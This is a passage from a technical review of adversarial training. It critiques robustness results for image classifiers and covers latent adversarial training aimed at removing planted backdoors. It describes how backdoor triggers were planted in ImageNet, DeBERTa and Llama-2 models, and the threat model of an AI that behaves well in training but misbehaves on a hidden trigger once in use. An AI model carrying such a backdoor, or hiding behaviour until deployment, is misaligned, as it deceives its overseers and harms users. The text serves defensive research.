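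Training alternates between two steps. The attack changes the pixels of all the images, within the usual budget, to increase D. The weight update then lowers the ordinary classification loss on the changed images. Unlike in the standard min-max problem, the two steps optimize different quantities.

The attack doesn't use labels. This was one of Zhang and Wang's main aims, because they wanted to avoid label leaking, where the perturbation reveals the correct class and the network learns to classify by the perturbation instead of the image. They also argued that ordinary attacks focus too much on the current decision boundary and neglect other directions that matter for robustness.

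The matching can overlook a perturbation that swaps features between classes. Suppose a batch has one cat with features (1, 0) and one dog with features (0, 1), and a perturbation gives the cat features (0, 1) and the dog (1, 0). This is about as damaging as an attack can be, since each image now has the features of the other class. Comparing each image with its own original gives an average cost of 1. Optimal transport instead matches the clean cat with the perturbed dog and the clean dog with the perturbed cat, at a cost of 0. The search for a large D therefore favors features that are new to the batch over features that belong to another class in it. This fits Zhang and Wang's aim of looking beyond the decision boundary, but it could also leave some of the most damaging perturbations out of training.

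They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a single attack step per batch. The table compares their results at 8/255 with those of a PGD-trained network with the same architecture. The CW attack is PGD with a different loss, the gap between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the correct class.

| Attack | PGD training | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 90.0% |
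| FGSM | 54.9% | 78.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 44.9% | 70.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 44.8% | 68.6% |
| CW, 100 steps | 45.4% | 60.6% |

A gain of 15 points or more in robust accuracy, with 4 points more clean accuracy, would have been a remarkable advance.

### The retest and gradient masking

Croce and Hein retested the released network with AutoAttack and found a robust accuracy of 36.64%, 24 points below even the lowest figure in the table above. The network from Mądry's group, a slightly deeper WideResNet with plain PGD training, is included for comparison:

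| Attack | Feature scattering | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 64.42% | 44.75% |
| APGD-DLR, untargeted | 48.96% | 46.03% |
| APGD-DLR, targeted | 37.29% | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 38.48% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 36.64% | 44.04% |

Feature scattering scores 20 points higher than PGD training under APGD-CE but 7 points lower under the full ensemble. It does provide some robustness, since an ordinary network would have close to 0% accuracy, but PGD training provides more.

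The gap looks like gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled the feature-scattering network more often than APGD-CE did, but it was much weaker than APGD-CE on the PGD-trained network. Athalye and colleagues listed several symptoms of gradient masking, including an attack without access to the model's weights beating one with access. Attacks using the gradients of other losses still found adversarial examples that attacks using the cross-entropy gradient missed, so the masking was only partial.

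The vanishing cross-entropy gradient that Croce and Hein describe probably isn't the main problem here. Zhang and Wang trained with heavy label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class to about one half and splits the rest among the other classes. A network trained this way should rarely give any class a probability close enough to 1 for the gradient to vanish.

Label smoothing may cause a different problem. An attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient raises every wrong class's score in proportion to its current probability. If the nine wrong classes have similar probabilities, the attack pushes toward all of them at once and makes little progress toward any. A targeted attack avoids this by trying one wrong class at a time. Switching APGD-DLR from untargeted to targeted lowered the feature-scattering network's accuracy by 11.7 points, compared with 1.8 points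 for the PGD-trained network. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, and the feature-scattering perturbations may also have distorted the loss surface.

The original results already showed some warning signs. PGD and CW attacks gave nearly the same accuracy on the PGD-trained network, but on the feature-scattering network they differed by 8 points, and on CIFAR-100 by almost 16 (46.2% against 30.6%). On SVHN, accuracy fell from 62.9% after 20 steps of PGD to 52.0% after 100, so 20 steps were too few for the attack to converge.

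Zhang and Wang checked for gradient masking with transferred adversarial examples, and the network classified 80% to 89% of them correctly. They took this as a sign that training had found a genuine solution. But transferred examples are often weak, and these fooled the network far less often than attacks that used its own gradients.

The retest also makes it hard to tell whether optimal transport helped. When Zhang and Wang compared each image only with its own perturbed version, accuracy under the 100-step CW attack was 50.6%, 10 points lower than with optimal transport. But that attack overstated the full method's robustness by 24 points, so the 10-point gain could come entirely from masking.

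### Pixel attacks guided by hidden features

If a network's output gives misleading gradients, an attacker can try to get better ones from its hidden layers. Yu and colleagues built their attack, LAFEAT, on this idea. It still changes only the pixels, within the usual budget:

1. Freeze the defended network and attach a small classifier to the output of each residual block. This averages each channel over the image and applies one linear layer. Train these classifiers on ordinary training images.
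2. Choose a block to attack. The second-to-last block was the weakest point in most networks.
3. Search for a pixel change that fools a weighted mixture of the hidden classifier and the network's own output.
4. Give the resulting image to the original network, without the added classifier. The attack succeeds only if that network's prediction is wrong.

With w for the weight on the hidden classifier, the search maximizes the cross-entropy loss of the combined scores

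(1 − w) · z_out / σ_out + w · z_hidden / σ_hidden

where z stands for a set of class scores and σ for the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong one. Dividing by σ means that a network can't weaken the attack by making all its scores very large. If the hidden classifier is already wrong, the attack drops it and concentrates on the output. Yu and colleagues tried up to ten values of w for each image, and also targeted each wrong class in turn.

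They tested 20 published CIFAR-10 defenses. The table includes two methods that haven't come up before. Stylized adversarial defense uses a neural network to generate adversarial training images, and manifold regularization adds a penalty meant to keep the loss surface smooth.

| Defense | Published | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| PGD training, Robustness library | 53.29% | 49.21% | 49.09% |
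| YOPO | 47.98% | 44.83% | 44.71% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |

LAFEAT's results were lower than the published ones for every defense, by anything from 0.1 to 77 points. (The paper reports a drop of 40 points for a defense called neural level sets, but this looks like a mistake. Its "published" figure of 79.67% is what Croce and Hein measured with APGD-CE, and they give the originally reported accuracy as 43.17%.)

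AutoAttack had already found most of these weaknesses. LAFEAT improved on AutoAttack by at most 2.3 points, and on 12 of the 20 defenses by at most 0.22 points, or 22 test images. These figures come from a version that may run the network 100,000 times per image. A version with at most 6,000 runs, compared with AutoAttack's 8,300, also beat AutoAttack on all 20 defenses, by almost as much.

Yu and colleagues conclude that evaluations should no longer treat a network as a single function from image to output. Their evidence is strongest for networks with masked gradients. LAFEAT outperformed AutoAttack by the widest margin on defenses such as stylized adversarial defense and manifold regularization, whose published figures were badly inflated. For TRADES and plain PGD training, attacking through the hidden layers found hardly anything that attacking the output had missed. Similarly, Sinha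 and colleagues' Latent Attack was about as strong as PGD. If pixel changes could reach serious weaknesses in the hidden layers of these networks, one of these attacks should have done much better.

Yu and colleagues also tried strengthening the hidden features. They trained two WideResNets with the usual seven-step PGD, and in one they attached classifiers to the residual blocks and trained those adversarially along with the output.

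| Test | PGD training | With hidden classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.56% | 83.53% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.06% | 47.17% |
| LAFEAT without hidden features | 41.21% | 41.50% |
| LAFEAT | 41.05% | 41.26% |

The paper presents this as improved robustness, but the gains are between 11 and 29 images out of 10,000, and a second training run could easily reverse them. The 4-point gain in clean accuracy is more interesting, but the baseline's 79.56% is low for PGD training on a WideResNet, so part of that gain might disappear with better training settings.

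### The clustering account

*Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* tries to explain why LAFEAT works against adversarially trained networks. For each layer, it averages each class's training activations to get a class center, then assigns each test image to the nearest center. The share of correct assignments is the layer's clustering accuracy. In adversarially trained ResNet-18s, clustering accuracy rose with depth until it roughly matched the whole network's accuracy.

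The match also held under PGD but not under LAFEAT, which damaged the clusters in the hidden layers less than PGD did but fooled the network more often. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 38.75% accuracy under PGD and 37.05% under LAFEAT, and one trained with TRADES had 44.88% and 42.02%. LAFEAT also moved the activations of the last convolutional layer less than PGD did.

The paper's explanation is that ordinary adversarial training covers too narrow a range of perturbations. PGD on cross-entropy tends to push hidden activations along the gradient of that loss, so the network learns to resist large shifts in those directions. LAFEAT finds pixel changes that cause smaller shifts, which the network did not encounter in training.

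A simpler explanation may account for at least part of this. Yu and colleagues define LAFEAT to stop as soon as the image fools the network, while PGD normally uses all its steps and keeps raising the loss after the prediction is wrong. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary will move the activations less and leave more of them near the correct center, even if it exploits the same weakness. Comparing LAFEAT with a version of PGD that stops at the first success would separate the two explanations.

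The proposed remedy, sufficient adversarial training (SAT), changes both halves of the training problem. Its attack looks for pixel changes r that raise the loss while moving the hidden activations as little as possible:

max over r of L(f(x + r), y) − (Λ/n) · Σ ‖h_l(x + r) − h_l(x)‖₂

The sum runs over n layers in the last residual block. Λ is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum, so that training covers both ordinary PGD perturbations and ones that barely change the features. The weight update then also penalizes the spread of each class's activations around its center, but SAT never perturbs the activations directly.

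The table compares the same kind of training with and without SAT. AWP perturbs the network's weights during adversarial training, much as Lin and colleagues' later method does.

| Network and training | AutoAttack, without SAT | AutoAttack, with SAT | LAFEAT, without SAT | LAFEAT, with SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 38.02% | 42.52% | 37.05% | 43.08% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 43.38% | 43.69% | 42.02% | 45.35% |
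| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 44.24% | 44.10% | 41.71% | 43.75% |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 47.57% | 48.28% | 45.31% | 49.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10, AWP | 50.14% | 51.44% | 48.61% | 54.70% |

SAT helps against LAFEAT by 2 to 6 points in every row. Under AutoAttack, it helps the PGD-trained ResNet-18 by 4.5 points but makes almost no difference to the PGD-trained WideResNet. The remaining gains are 1.3 points or less.

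Without SAT, LAFEAT was the stronger attack in every row. With SAT, AutoAttack was stronger in all but one, so part of the gain in the LAFEAT columns probably came from SAT making LAFEAT less effective rather than making the network more robust. The fairest measure is the lower of the two accuracies, since true robustness can't be higher than either. By that measure, SAT improved robustness by 1.7 to 5.5 points.

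Even this depends on how well both attacks worked. LAFEAT lowered accuracy 2.3 points more than AutoAttack did on the TRADES-trained WideResNet in this comparison, but only 0.14 points more on the TRADES network that Yu and colleagues tested. Some of the improvement could also come from the number of attack steps used in training, which was ten for SAT and seven for the PGD baseline.

Another test used images from a diffusion model as extra training data. With 100,000 generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.27% for TRADES and 53.36% for TRADES with SAT. With a million, accuracy was 63.46% and 63.56%. Using the larger set of images therefore raised accuracy by about 10 points, while adding SAT raised it by about 0.1.

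### What the most robust classifiers use

The leading classifiers also rely heavily on more data and larger networks. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of robust classifiers with a collection of models that anyone can download. It tests entries with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defense, in order to list the best known estimate of each model's robustness.

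In a version of the collection whose newest entries date from 2024, the top CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 is a 94-layer WideResNet from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) has two more models in the top ten, a WideResNet-28-10 with 67.31% robust accuracy and a much larger WideResNet-70-16 with 70.69%. Other high entries change the architecture or the loss, or combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one to recover clean accuracy, while TRADES ranks 64th.

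None of the 75 robust CIFAR-10 entries has hidden-layer perturbation in its title, though the rules don't exclude it. Croce and colleagues reject defenses that randomize the prediction, run an optimization at test time or generally have zero gradients, but hidden-layer training changes only how a network learns. Sinha and colleagues' network is not in the downloadable collection. Its AutoAttack result would put it near the bottom, and feature scattering would come last among the robust models.

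This comparison is unfair to the older methods, which used smaller networks and no generated images. The ranking shows that hidden-layer perturbation isn't needed to reach the best known results, but not whether adding it to a leading training method would help. The fine-tuning method would be easy to try on one of the top models, since it starts from a network already trained to be robust.

MeanSparse is the closest thing to a hidden-layer defense near the top of the ranking. It edits a trained network's features by suppressing small deviations from their average. Its best entry is second, with 73.10% robust accuracy, behind an unedited network of the same architecture. Its other entry, at 68.94%, also ranks below the unedited version of its architecture, at 71.07%. Bunzel's 2026 comparison gave first place to a network with 75.28% robust accuracy and the same clean accuracy as MeanSparse's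 best entry, 93.6%. The two are probably the same model, and if so, a stronger attack has since removed its lead.

On ImageNet, the 2026 method that matches a classifier's representations to a diffusion model's likewise uses hidden features but perturbs only the pixels.

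## An ImageNet test on backdoors and unseen attacks

Most earlier studies tested hidden-layer training against kinds of pixel attack that developers already knew about. Casper and colleagues gave the method a safety purpose, removing failures for which the developer has no triggering example. Their study, first posted in March 2024 and revised until July 2025, includes an experiment on the full ImageNet dataset and smaller experiments on text.

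### Failures the developer can't reproduce

Ordinary adversarial training can fix only the failures that its attack can find. Suppose a network has a backdoor that makes it classify any picture containing a smiley emoji as a bullfrog. Small pixel changes rarely produce anything like an emoji, so the training loss stays low and the backdoor remains.

Casper and colleagues chose their threat model to fit such cases. They assume that the finished network will receive only images, some of which may contain triggers or attacks that nobody anticipated. They don't assume that anyone will attack its hidden layers, so they perturb those layers only as a training method, and robustness to these perturbations has no value in itself.

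They hypothesize that a failure that is hard to trigger by changing the pixels may be easier to trigger by changing the hidden states. A typical ImageNet classifier takes 150,528 pixel values, and a search would have to arrange thousands of them into an emoji. Deeper layers compute more abstract features, so a few strongly active units may represent the emoji there. An attack could activate those units directly, and training against it would weaken their link to "bullfrog", even if no real image produces the perturbed state.

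In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compared this to engineers designing a building for five times its maximum load. The analogy is imperfect because such a building can also bear the maximum load itself, whereas a network that resists perturbations to its hidden layers may still fail on a small pixel change, as in the earlier two-pixel example.

There is some direct evidence that perturbing hidden features can activate a backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a planted patch trigger. They estimated the backdoor's direction by subtracting the average features of clean images from the average features of the same images with the trigger. Then they moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction without changing any pixels. The average probability of the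 backdoor's class rose from 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full displacement, and to almost 100% at full displacement.

So a suitable hidden perturbation exists, at least in that network. But Abad and colleagues needed triggered images to compute its direction, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger needs an attack that can find that direction without such images.

### Eight planted backdoors

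The backdoors follow a benchmark from the year before. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 to test whether interpretability tools could help people discover them. The 2024 study planted eight, four with patch triggers and four with natural features. The benchmark's versions of these two types were:

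| Trigger | Type | Planted answer | Success rate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch, on any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch, on any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch, on wallets only | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch, on red wolves only | Goose | 92.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Cellphone | 37.2% |
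| Donut | Natural feature | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Casper, Li and colleagues planted a patch backdoor by pasting the patch into one training image in 3,000 and changing the label. The patch covered about 8% of the image. They varied its position and color, added noise, and blurred its edges so that the network couldn't simply learn to detect a sharp border.

For the natural features, they changed only the labels. They used a detector to find training images that already contained a fork, for example, and relabeled them as cicadas. Each of these backdoors affected about one image in 1,500.

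### One epoch of repair

After planting the backdoors, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned the network for one epoch on clean ImageNet images. They compared LAT with adversarial training on the pixels and with random noise in the same hidden layer. Both adversarial methods used PGD. They ran each method with several perturbation budgets and tested several checkpoints from each run.

LAT perturbed the output of the last residual block. In a standard ResNet-50, this is a 7×7 grid with 2,048 channels, or about 100,000 activations. After this block, the network only averages each channel over the grid and applies one linear layer.

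Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed activations in the batch. The smallest is almost always 0 because the activations come out of a ReLU. If the largest were 12 and each unit could change by up to 0.5, a unit at 0.3 could fall only to 0 but could rise to 0.8. All units share the upper limit, so it restricts only the most active ones. Clipping therefore prevents negative activations but still permits many combinations that no image would produce.

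Averaging over 49 grid positions shrinks the control's independent random noise by a factor of seven, while a worst-case perturbation can push all 49 positions the same way and reach the class scores at full strength. If LAT outperforms noise of the same size, part of the reason may be that so little of the noise reaches those scores. Testing several budgets helps only if the largest ones were big enough to make up for this.

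### Attacks held out of training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) first described the benchmark that Casper and colleagues used for unseen attacks. The paper defines an unforeseen attack as one that the defense's designer doesn't know and that leaves the true label unchanged. Its examples include the adversarial fog, snow, Gabor patterns and JPEG changes that Lin, Lau and colleagues used to test training on a data manifold. The attacks adjust details such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes to cause as much damage as possible. Randomly generated fog or snow did much less harm.

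Casper and colleagues used a version with 20 attacks. They left out FGSM and PGD because they are too similar to the pixel attacks used in training, and tested on the other 18. They also tested each network on clean images and on images with the planted triggers.

### The area under the Pareto curve

Each checkpoint has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy, and developers may weigh these differently. One checkpoint dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominates. To compare methods with a single number, Casper and colleagues used the area under this frontier, which grows when a method offers better combinations of the two accuracies.

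The area depends on the corner it is measured from. Suppose method A produces one checkpoint with 70% clean and 30% robust accuracy and another with 66% and 40%, while method B produces one with 72% and 34% and another with 68% and 42%. If the corner is at 60% clean and 20% robust accuracy, A's first checkpoint covers a 10 × 10 rectangle and its second adds a 6 × 10 strip on top, for a total of 160.

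| Method | Area from (60%, 20%) | Area from (50%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 560 |
| B | 232 | 672 |
| B's advantage | 45% | 20% |

Moving the corner cuts B's advantage by more than half, even though the checkpoints are the same in both columns. This kind of percentage can show which method is ahead, but it doesn't measure the gain in accuracy or the share of attacks prevented.

### Results for patches and unseen attacks

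LAT checkpoints filled the whole frontier in all three image tests. Neither pixel training nor random noise contributed a single point. LAT's improvement in the area under the frontier exceeded that of pixel training by these amounts:

| Test | LAT's advantage over pixel training |
|---|---|
| 18 unseen attacks | 68% |
| Patch backdoors | 68% |
| Natural-feature backdoors | 1.5% |

The patch result is the best evidence for the method, because LAT weakened these backdoors even though the clean fine-tuning images contained no planted patches.

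The result for unseen attacks is harder to interpret because pixel training did so badly. Most checkpoints from most pixel-training runs were less robust to the 18 attacks than the network was before fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They scored a network by dividing its accuracy under each of six attacks by the accuracy that training on that attack can achieve, then averaging the six ratios and multiplying by 100.

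| Pixel budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 31.8 |

Large budgets undid some of the benefit, but even the largest gave more than double the score of ordinary training. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, since some of their own pixel-training checkpoints did improve. The difference may come from their short fine-tuning, because one epoch might be enough to disturb an ordinary network's features but not to replace them with robust ones. If so, LAT's 68% advantage applies to brief fine-tuning of an already trained network, and longer pixel training could close much of the gap.

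### Why natural triggers gave no advantage

Casper, Li and colleagues suggested that natural features may be the most realistic of their triggers, since networks learn similar associations from ordinary data. A 1.5% advantage on them would therefore be a disappointing result for LAT, but this test may provide little evidence about the method.

ImageNet itself contains the backdoor triggers. Casper and colleagues planted the fork backdoor by relabeling ordinary training images that had forks in them, and the clean version of the dataset includes those images with their correct labels. Unless they removed these images, all three methods trained on hundreds of images that contradicted each backdoor. Pixel training could then remove these backdoors about as well as LAT, and the test wouldn't measure whether a method can remove a backdoor without examples of its trigger.

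The natural triggers were also much weaker to begin with. In the 2023 network, they worked 37% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the patches, which left less room for any method to outperform the others. A better test would fine-tune on images from which a detector had removed every fork, apple, sandwich and donut.

### Did the attack find the backdoors?

The hypothesis is that LAT works by activating hidden failures during training. There are reasons to doubt this explanation, and the experiment measured whether the backdoors weakened, not whether training activated them.

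The attack was untargeted, meaning that it was designed to raise the loss rather than to produce a particular wrong class. As in other attacks that follow the cross-entropy gradient, each wrong class is weighted by its current probability. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a tabby cat a probability of 0.7 for tabby, 0.25 for tiger cat and 0.001 for bullfrog. Tiger cat then gets 250 times as much weight as bullfrog, so the attack pushes toward the mistake that was already likely and would find the bullfrog backdoor only by accident.

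Abad and colleagues observed something similar when they ran untargeted PGD on the input pixels of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. The backdoor's target class was among the classes that the attack reached least often. One network, whose trigger was a slight warping of the image, assigned only 1.03% of the attacked images to that class. This doesn't settle what happens in hidden layers, but it shows that an untargeted attack can miss a backdoor that the network certainly has.

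Perhaps LAT removed the patch backdoors indirectly. It may have widened the margins between all classes, which would make it harder for any single feature, including a planted one, to decide the prediction. Or the perturbations may have changed the network enough that it forgot faster whatever the clean data didn't reinforce. Someone could test this by recording how often the hidden-layer attack produced a backdoor's class during training, and whether it moved activations in the same direction as the trigger. Casper and colleagues left attacks aimed at a particular output to future work.

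### Mixed results on text

LAT's advantage was smaller and less consistent on text. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the baseline perturbed word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a language model's input. The first experiment trained a DeBERTa classifier to recognize descriptions of injuries, with eight deliberately mislabeled sentences each repeated 250 times in the training data. LAT at layer 3 of 24 beat embedding training by 1.1% in area on adversarial texts written by people and by 1.0% on the mislabeled sentences. The second experiment used a version of Llama-2-7b-chat in which eight keywords each triggered a memorized nonsense sentence. LAT removed these backdoors better than embedding training when the fine-tuning data came from one collection of conversations and worse when it came from another, though the backdoors were identical. With some settings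 and stopping times, embedding training, LAT and random noise all strengthened a backdoor, and a developer who didn't know the keyword couldn't have noticed.

### Choosing a layer for unknown failures

Casper and colleagues chose the layer for LAT by trying several and looking for high clean and robust performance. This is hard to do for the unforeseen failures LAT is meant to address, since a developer can't measure performance on failures that nobody has found. It also favors LAT over pixel training, as the layer choice did in Sinha and colleagues' study. They could have removed the problem by selecting the layer with half of the backdoors and attacks and reporting results on the other half.

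The layers that worked best to perturb are also hard to reconcile with the idea that hidden perturbations help because deep layers represent abstract concepts. If that were the reason, deep layers should work best in every model. They did in the ResNet-50, but in a sweep over DeBERTa's layers, with three training runs for each, most early layers did well and layer 3 did best.

Perturbing the ResNet-50's last hidden layer also goes against Goodfellow and colleagues' advice. However, fine-tuning could update the lower layers too, and much of the improvement probably came from changes to them.

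Casper and colleagues acknowledge that LAT was less predictable than pixel training and harder to configure, and that they had no principled way to choose the perturbation size. They also warn that robustness to hidden attacks could create a false sense of security. All the image results come from a single architecture, and nobody appears to have repeated the ImageNet experiment since. Follow-up work moved to language models. It includes *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, in which Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) removed backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) gives the broader hypothesis some support in language models, reporting that the success of some attacks on weights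 or activations correlates with the success of held-out input attacks.

### Other ways into the same backdoor

Testing a repaired network only with the planted triggers may overstate how much of the backdoor was removed. Abad and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 networks with existing defenses, then searched for new pixel changes that made the networks predict the backdoor's class, favoring changes that also moved the features in the backdoor's direction. One of the defenses, BAN, is closely related to LAT because it fine-tunes the network under adversarial perturbations of its neurons. Another, neural attention distillation, trains the network to imitate the attention patterns of a clean one.

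| Repair | Success of the original trigger | Success of the new pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8–21% | 74–87% |
| Neural attention distillation | 7–10% | 63–85% |

A success rate of about 10% is chance level for ten classes, so most of these networks look repaired by the usual test.

The new pixel changes don't prove that the backdoors survived, however. Their budget was 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and ordinary networks with no backdoor also tend to fail under targeted attacks of that size. The search rewarded movement in the backdoor's direction, but any attack that reaches the target class will probably move the features partly that way. Abad and colleagues note that a high success rate alone doesn't show that an attack used the backdoor. It would be more informative to run the same search on a network that never had a backdoor and on one that LAT had repaired.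 If the search succeeded more often on the repaired network, some of the backdoor would still be there.

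## From word embeddings to safety training of language models

A word can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter; it can only be replaced with another word. To search for small harmful changes to text with gradients, researchers therefore had to apply the perturbation inside the network, at the word embeddings or deeper.

### Perturbing word embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word, to classify reviews and articles. Write s for all the embeddings of a text joined into one long vector. The perturbation is a single step that makes the correct label y less likely:

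r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

The budget here limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so numbers with larger gradients change more, whereas FGSM changes every number by the same amount. A variant called virtual adversarial training can also learn from unlabeled text. It looks for the change that most alters the network's predicted probabilities and trains the network to keep them the same despite that change.

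Miyato and colleagues saw that the network could make a perturbation of fixed size insignificant by learning very large embeddings, a problem Goodfellow had also found in maxout networks. To prevent this, they subtracted the mean embedding from each one and divided by the standard deviation, with both statistics weighted by word frequency. This cancels any overall growth in the embeddings. Later layers can still amplify the embeddings, but they amplify the perturbation too.

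The main test used IMDB movie reviews, with 25,000 labeled reviews for training, 50,000 unlabeled ones and 25,000 for testing.

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Embedding dropout only | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labeled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, labeled and unlabeled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial | 6.09% |

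Adversarial training avoided about 295 of the baseline's 1,850 mistakes, while random noise on the same reviews avoided about 50. Miyato and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry, because in a high-dimensional space a random change is almost perpendicular to the gradient, the most harmful direction. An average review has 239 words with 256 numbers each, or about 61,000 dimensions, so typically only about 1/250 of a random change's length points in that direction. But random noise on labeled and unlabeled reviews together achieved two-fifths of the gain from virtual adversarial training, so part of that gain probably came from the additional text. Virtual adversarial training had an error of 5.91%, only about eight reviews better than the best earlier model's 5.94%.

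The method also changed the embeddings. A network pretrained to predict words places "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbor of "good", and after adversarial training it was the nineteenth. However, on short Rotten Tomatoes reviews with few labels, the label-free version raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%.

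Miyato and colleagues said that they did not intend the method as a defense. A perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word, so an attacker who can only type text can't produce one.

### FreeLB and pretrained transformers

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, applied multi-step embedding perturbations to BERT and related models, which are transformers pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned for a task. Standard PGD training discards the weight gradients from every attack step and trains only on the final perturbation. FreeLB computes gradients for both the perturbation and the weights at each of K steps, then updates the weights once with the average weight gradient. The network therefore learns from K perturbations of increasing strength with about as much computation as it takes to find one.

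On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. For the stronger RoBERTa-large, an ensemble of seven FreeLB models scored 88.8, compared with a published 88.5. The gains were larger on some small tasks. RoBERTa's median score over five runs rose from 85.6 to 88.1 on RTE, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On grade-school science questions, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.8% on the easy set and from 64.4% to 65.4% on the hard one.

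Zhu and colleagues contrast these gains with the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes in vision. The comparison is loose because FreeLB's budget only had to be small enough to improve results, while a vision defense has to cover a stated pixel budget even if that lowers clean accuracy.

They also call their attack strictly stronger than one that replaces words, since it can make changes that no word replacement can. That holds only if the budget is large enough, because replacing a word can move its embedding further than ε, and training within the budget then guarantees nothing about the replacement. Their robustness test also used embeddings, measuring how much a 2,000-step PGD attack on them could raise the loss. On CoLA, the median increase was 0.00014 after FreeLB, 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0128 after standard adversarial training with PGD, which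 therefore made the network more sensitive than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Unlike Miyato and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues did not normalize the embeddings. Fine-tuning is short and starts from embeddings that already work, so the embeddings may have little opportunity to grow.

### Adversarial training on descriptions

The idea of using adversarial training to make advanced AI systems safe developed separately. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) considered a model that behaves well throughout training but would behave unacceptably on some input once in use. An adversary could search for such inputs, but some are impossible to construct during training. Hubinger's example, which comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored,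 though someone may publish the factors later.

Christiano's solution was to relax the adversary's task by letting it describe an input rather than produce one. The description, called a pseudo-input, might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would behave on such an input, and training penalizes the model if that behavior would be bad. Christiano required that a good model be able to behave acceptably on every permitted description, and that the adversary be able to easily find a description on which the model would behave badly, if one exists.

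Hubinger added probabilities, so that far-fetched descriptions count for less. For a description α, the overseer estimates how likely such an input is during use and how likely the model is to misbehave on it. The penalty is the largest product the adversary can find:

max over α of P(α occurs) · P(misbehavior | α)

A situation with a 1% chance of occurring and a 50% chance of misbehavior gives a penalty of 0.005. The overseer could be a person who consults the model itself, or a stronger system built from copies of it.

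This moves the difficulty to the overseer, who has to predict the model's behavior on inputs that nobody can run. Hubinger concluded that the proposal has little chance of working without transparency tools good enough to reveal what the model would do. The post builds on Christiano's proposal and earlier theoretical work on learned optimization. It contains no experiments on neural networks and cites none of the vision experiments with hidden layers.

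In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) made the proposal concrete by letting the adversary edit the model's activations. If the model contains a switch that turns on when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, the adversary can turn it on without knowing the factors. In Hubinger's terms, the edited hidden state describes whatever inputs would produce it, although there may be none.

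Jermyn also proposed three limits on the adversary. It should not touch the last few layers, where it could force a bad output. It should edit only a small share of each layer's activations, perhaps 10%. Each edit should also be small. The first limit resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' advice against perturbing the last hidden layer, though the reason is different. A commenter objected to the third limit. If the switch is a single unit that jumps from 0 to 50, an adversary who can add only 5 can't flip it directly. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the edits instead, so that the adversary could make one large change or many small ones.

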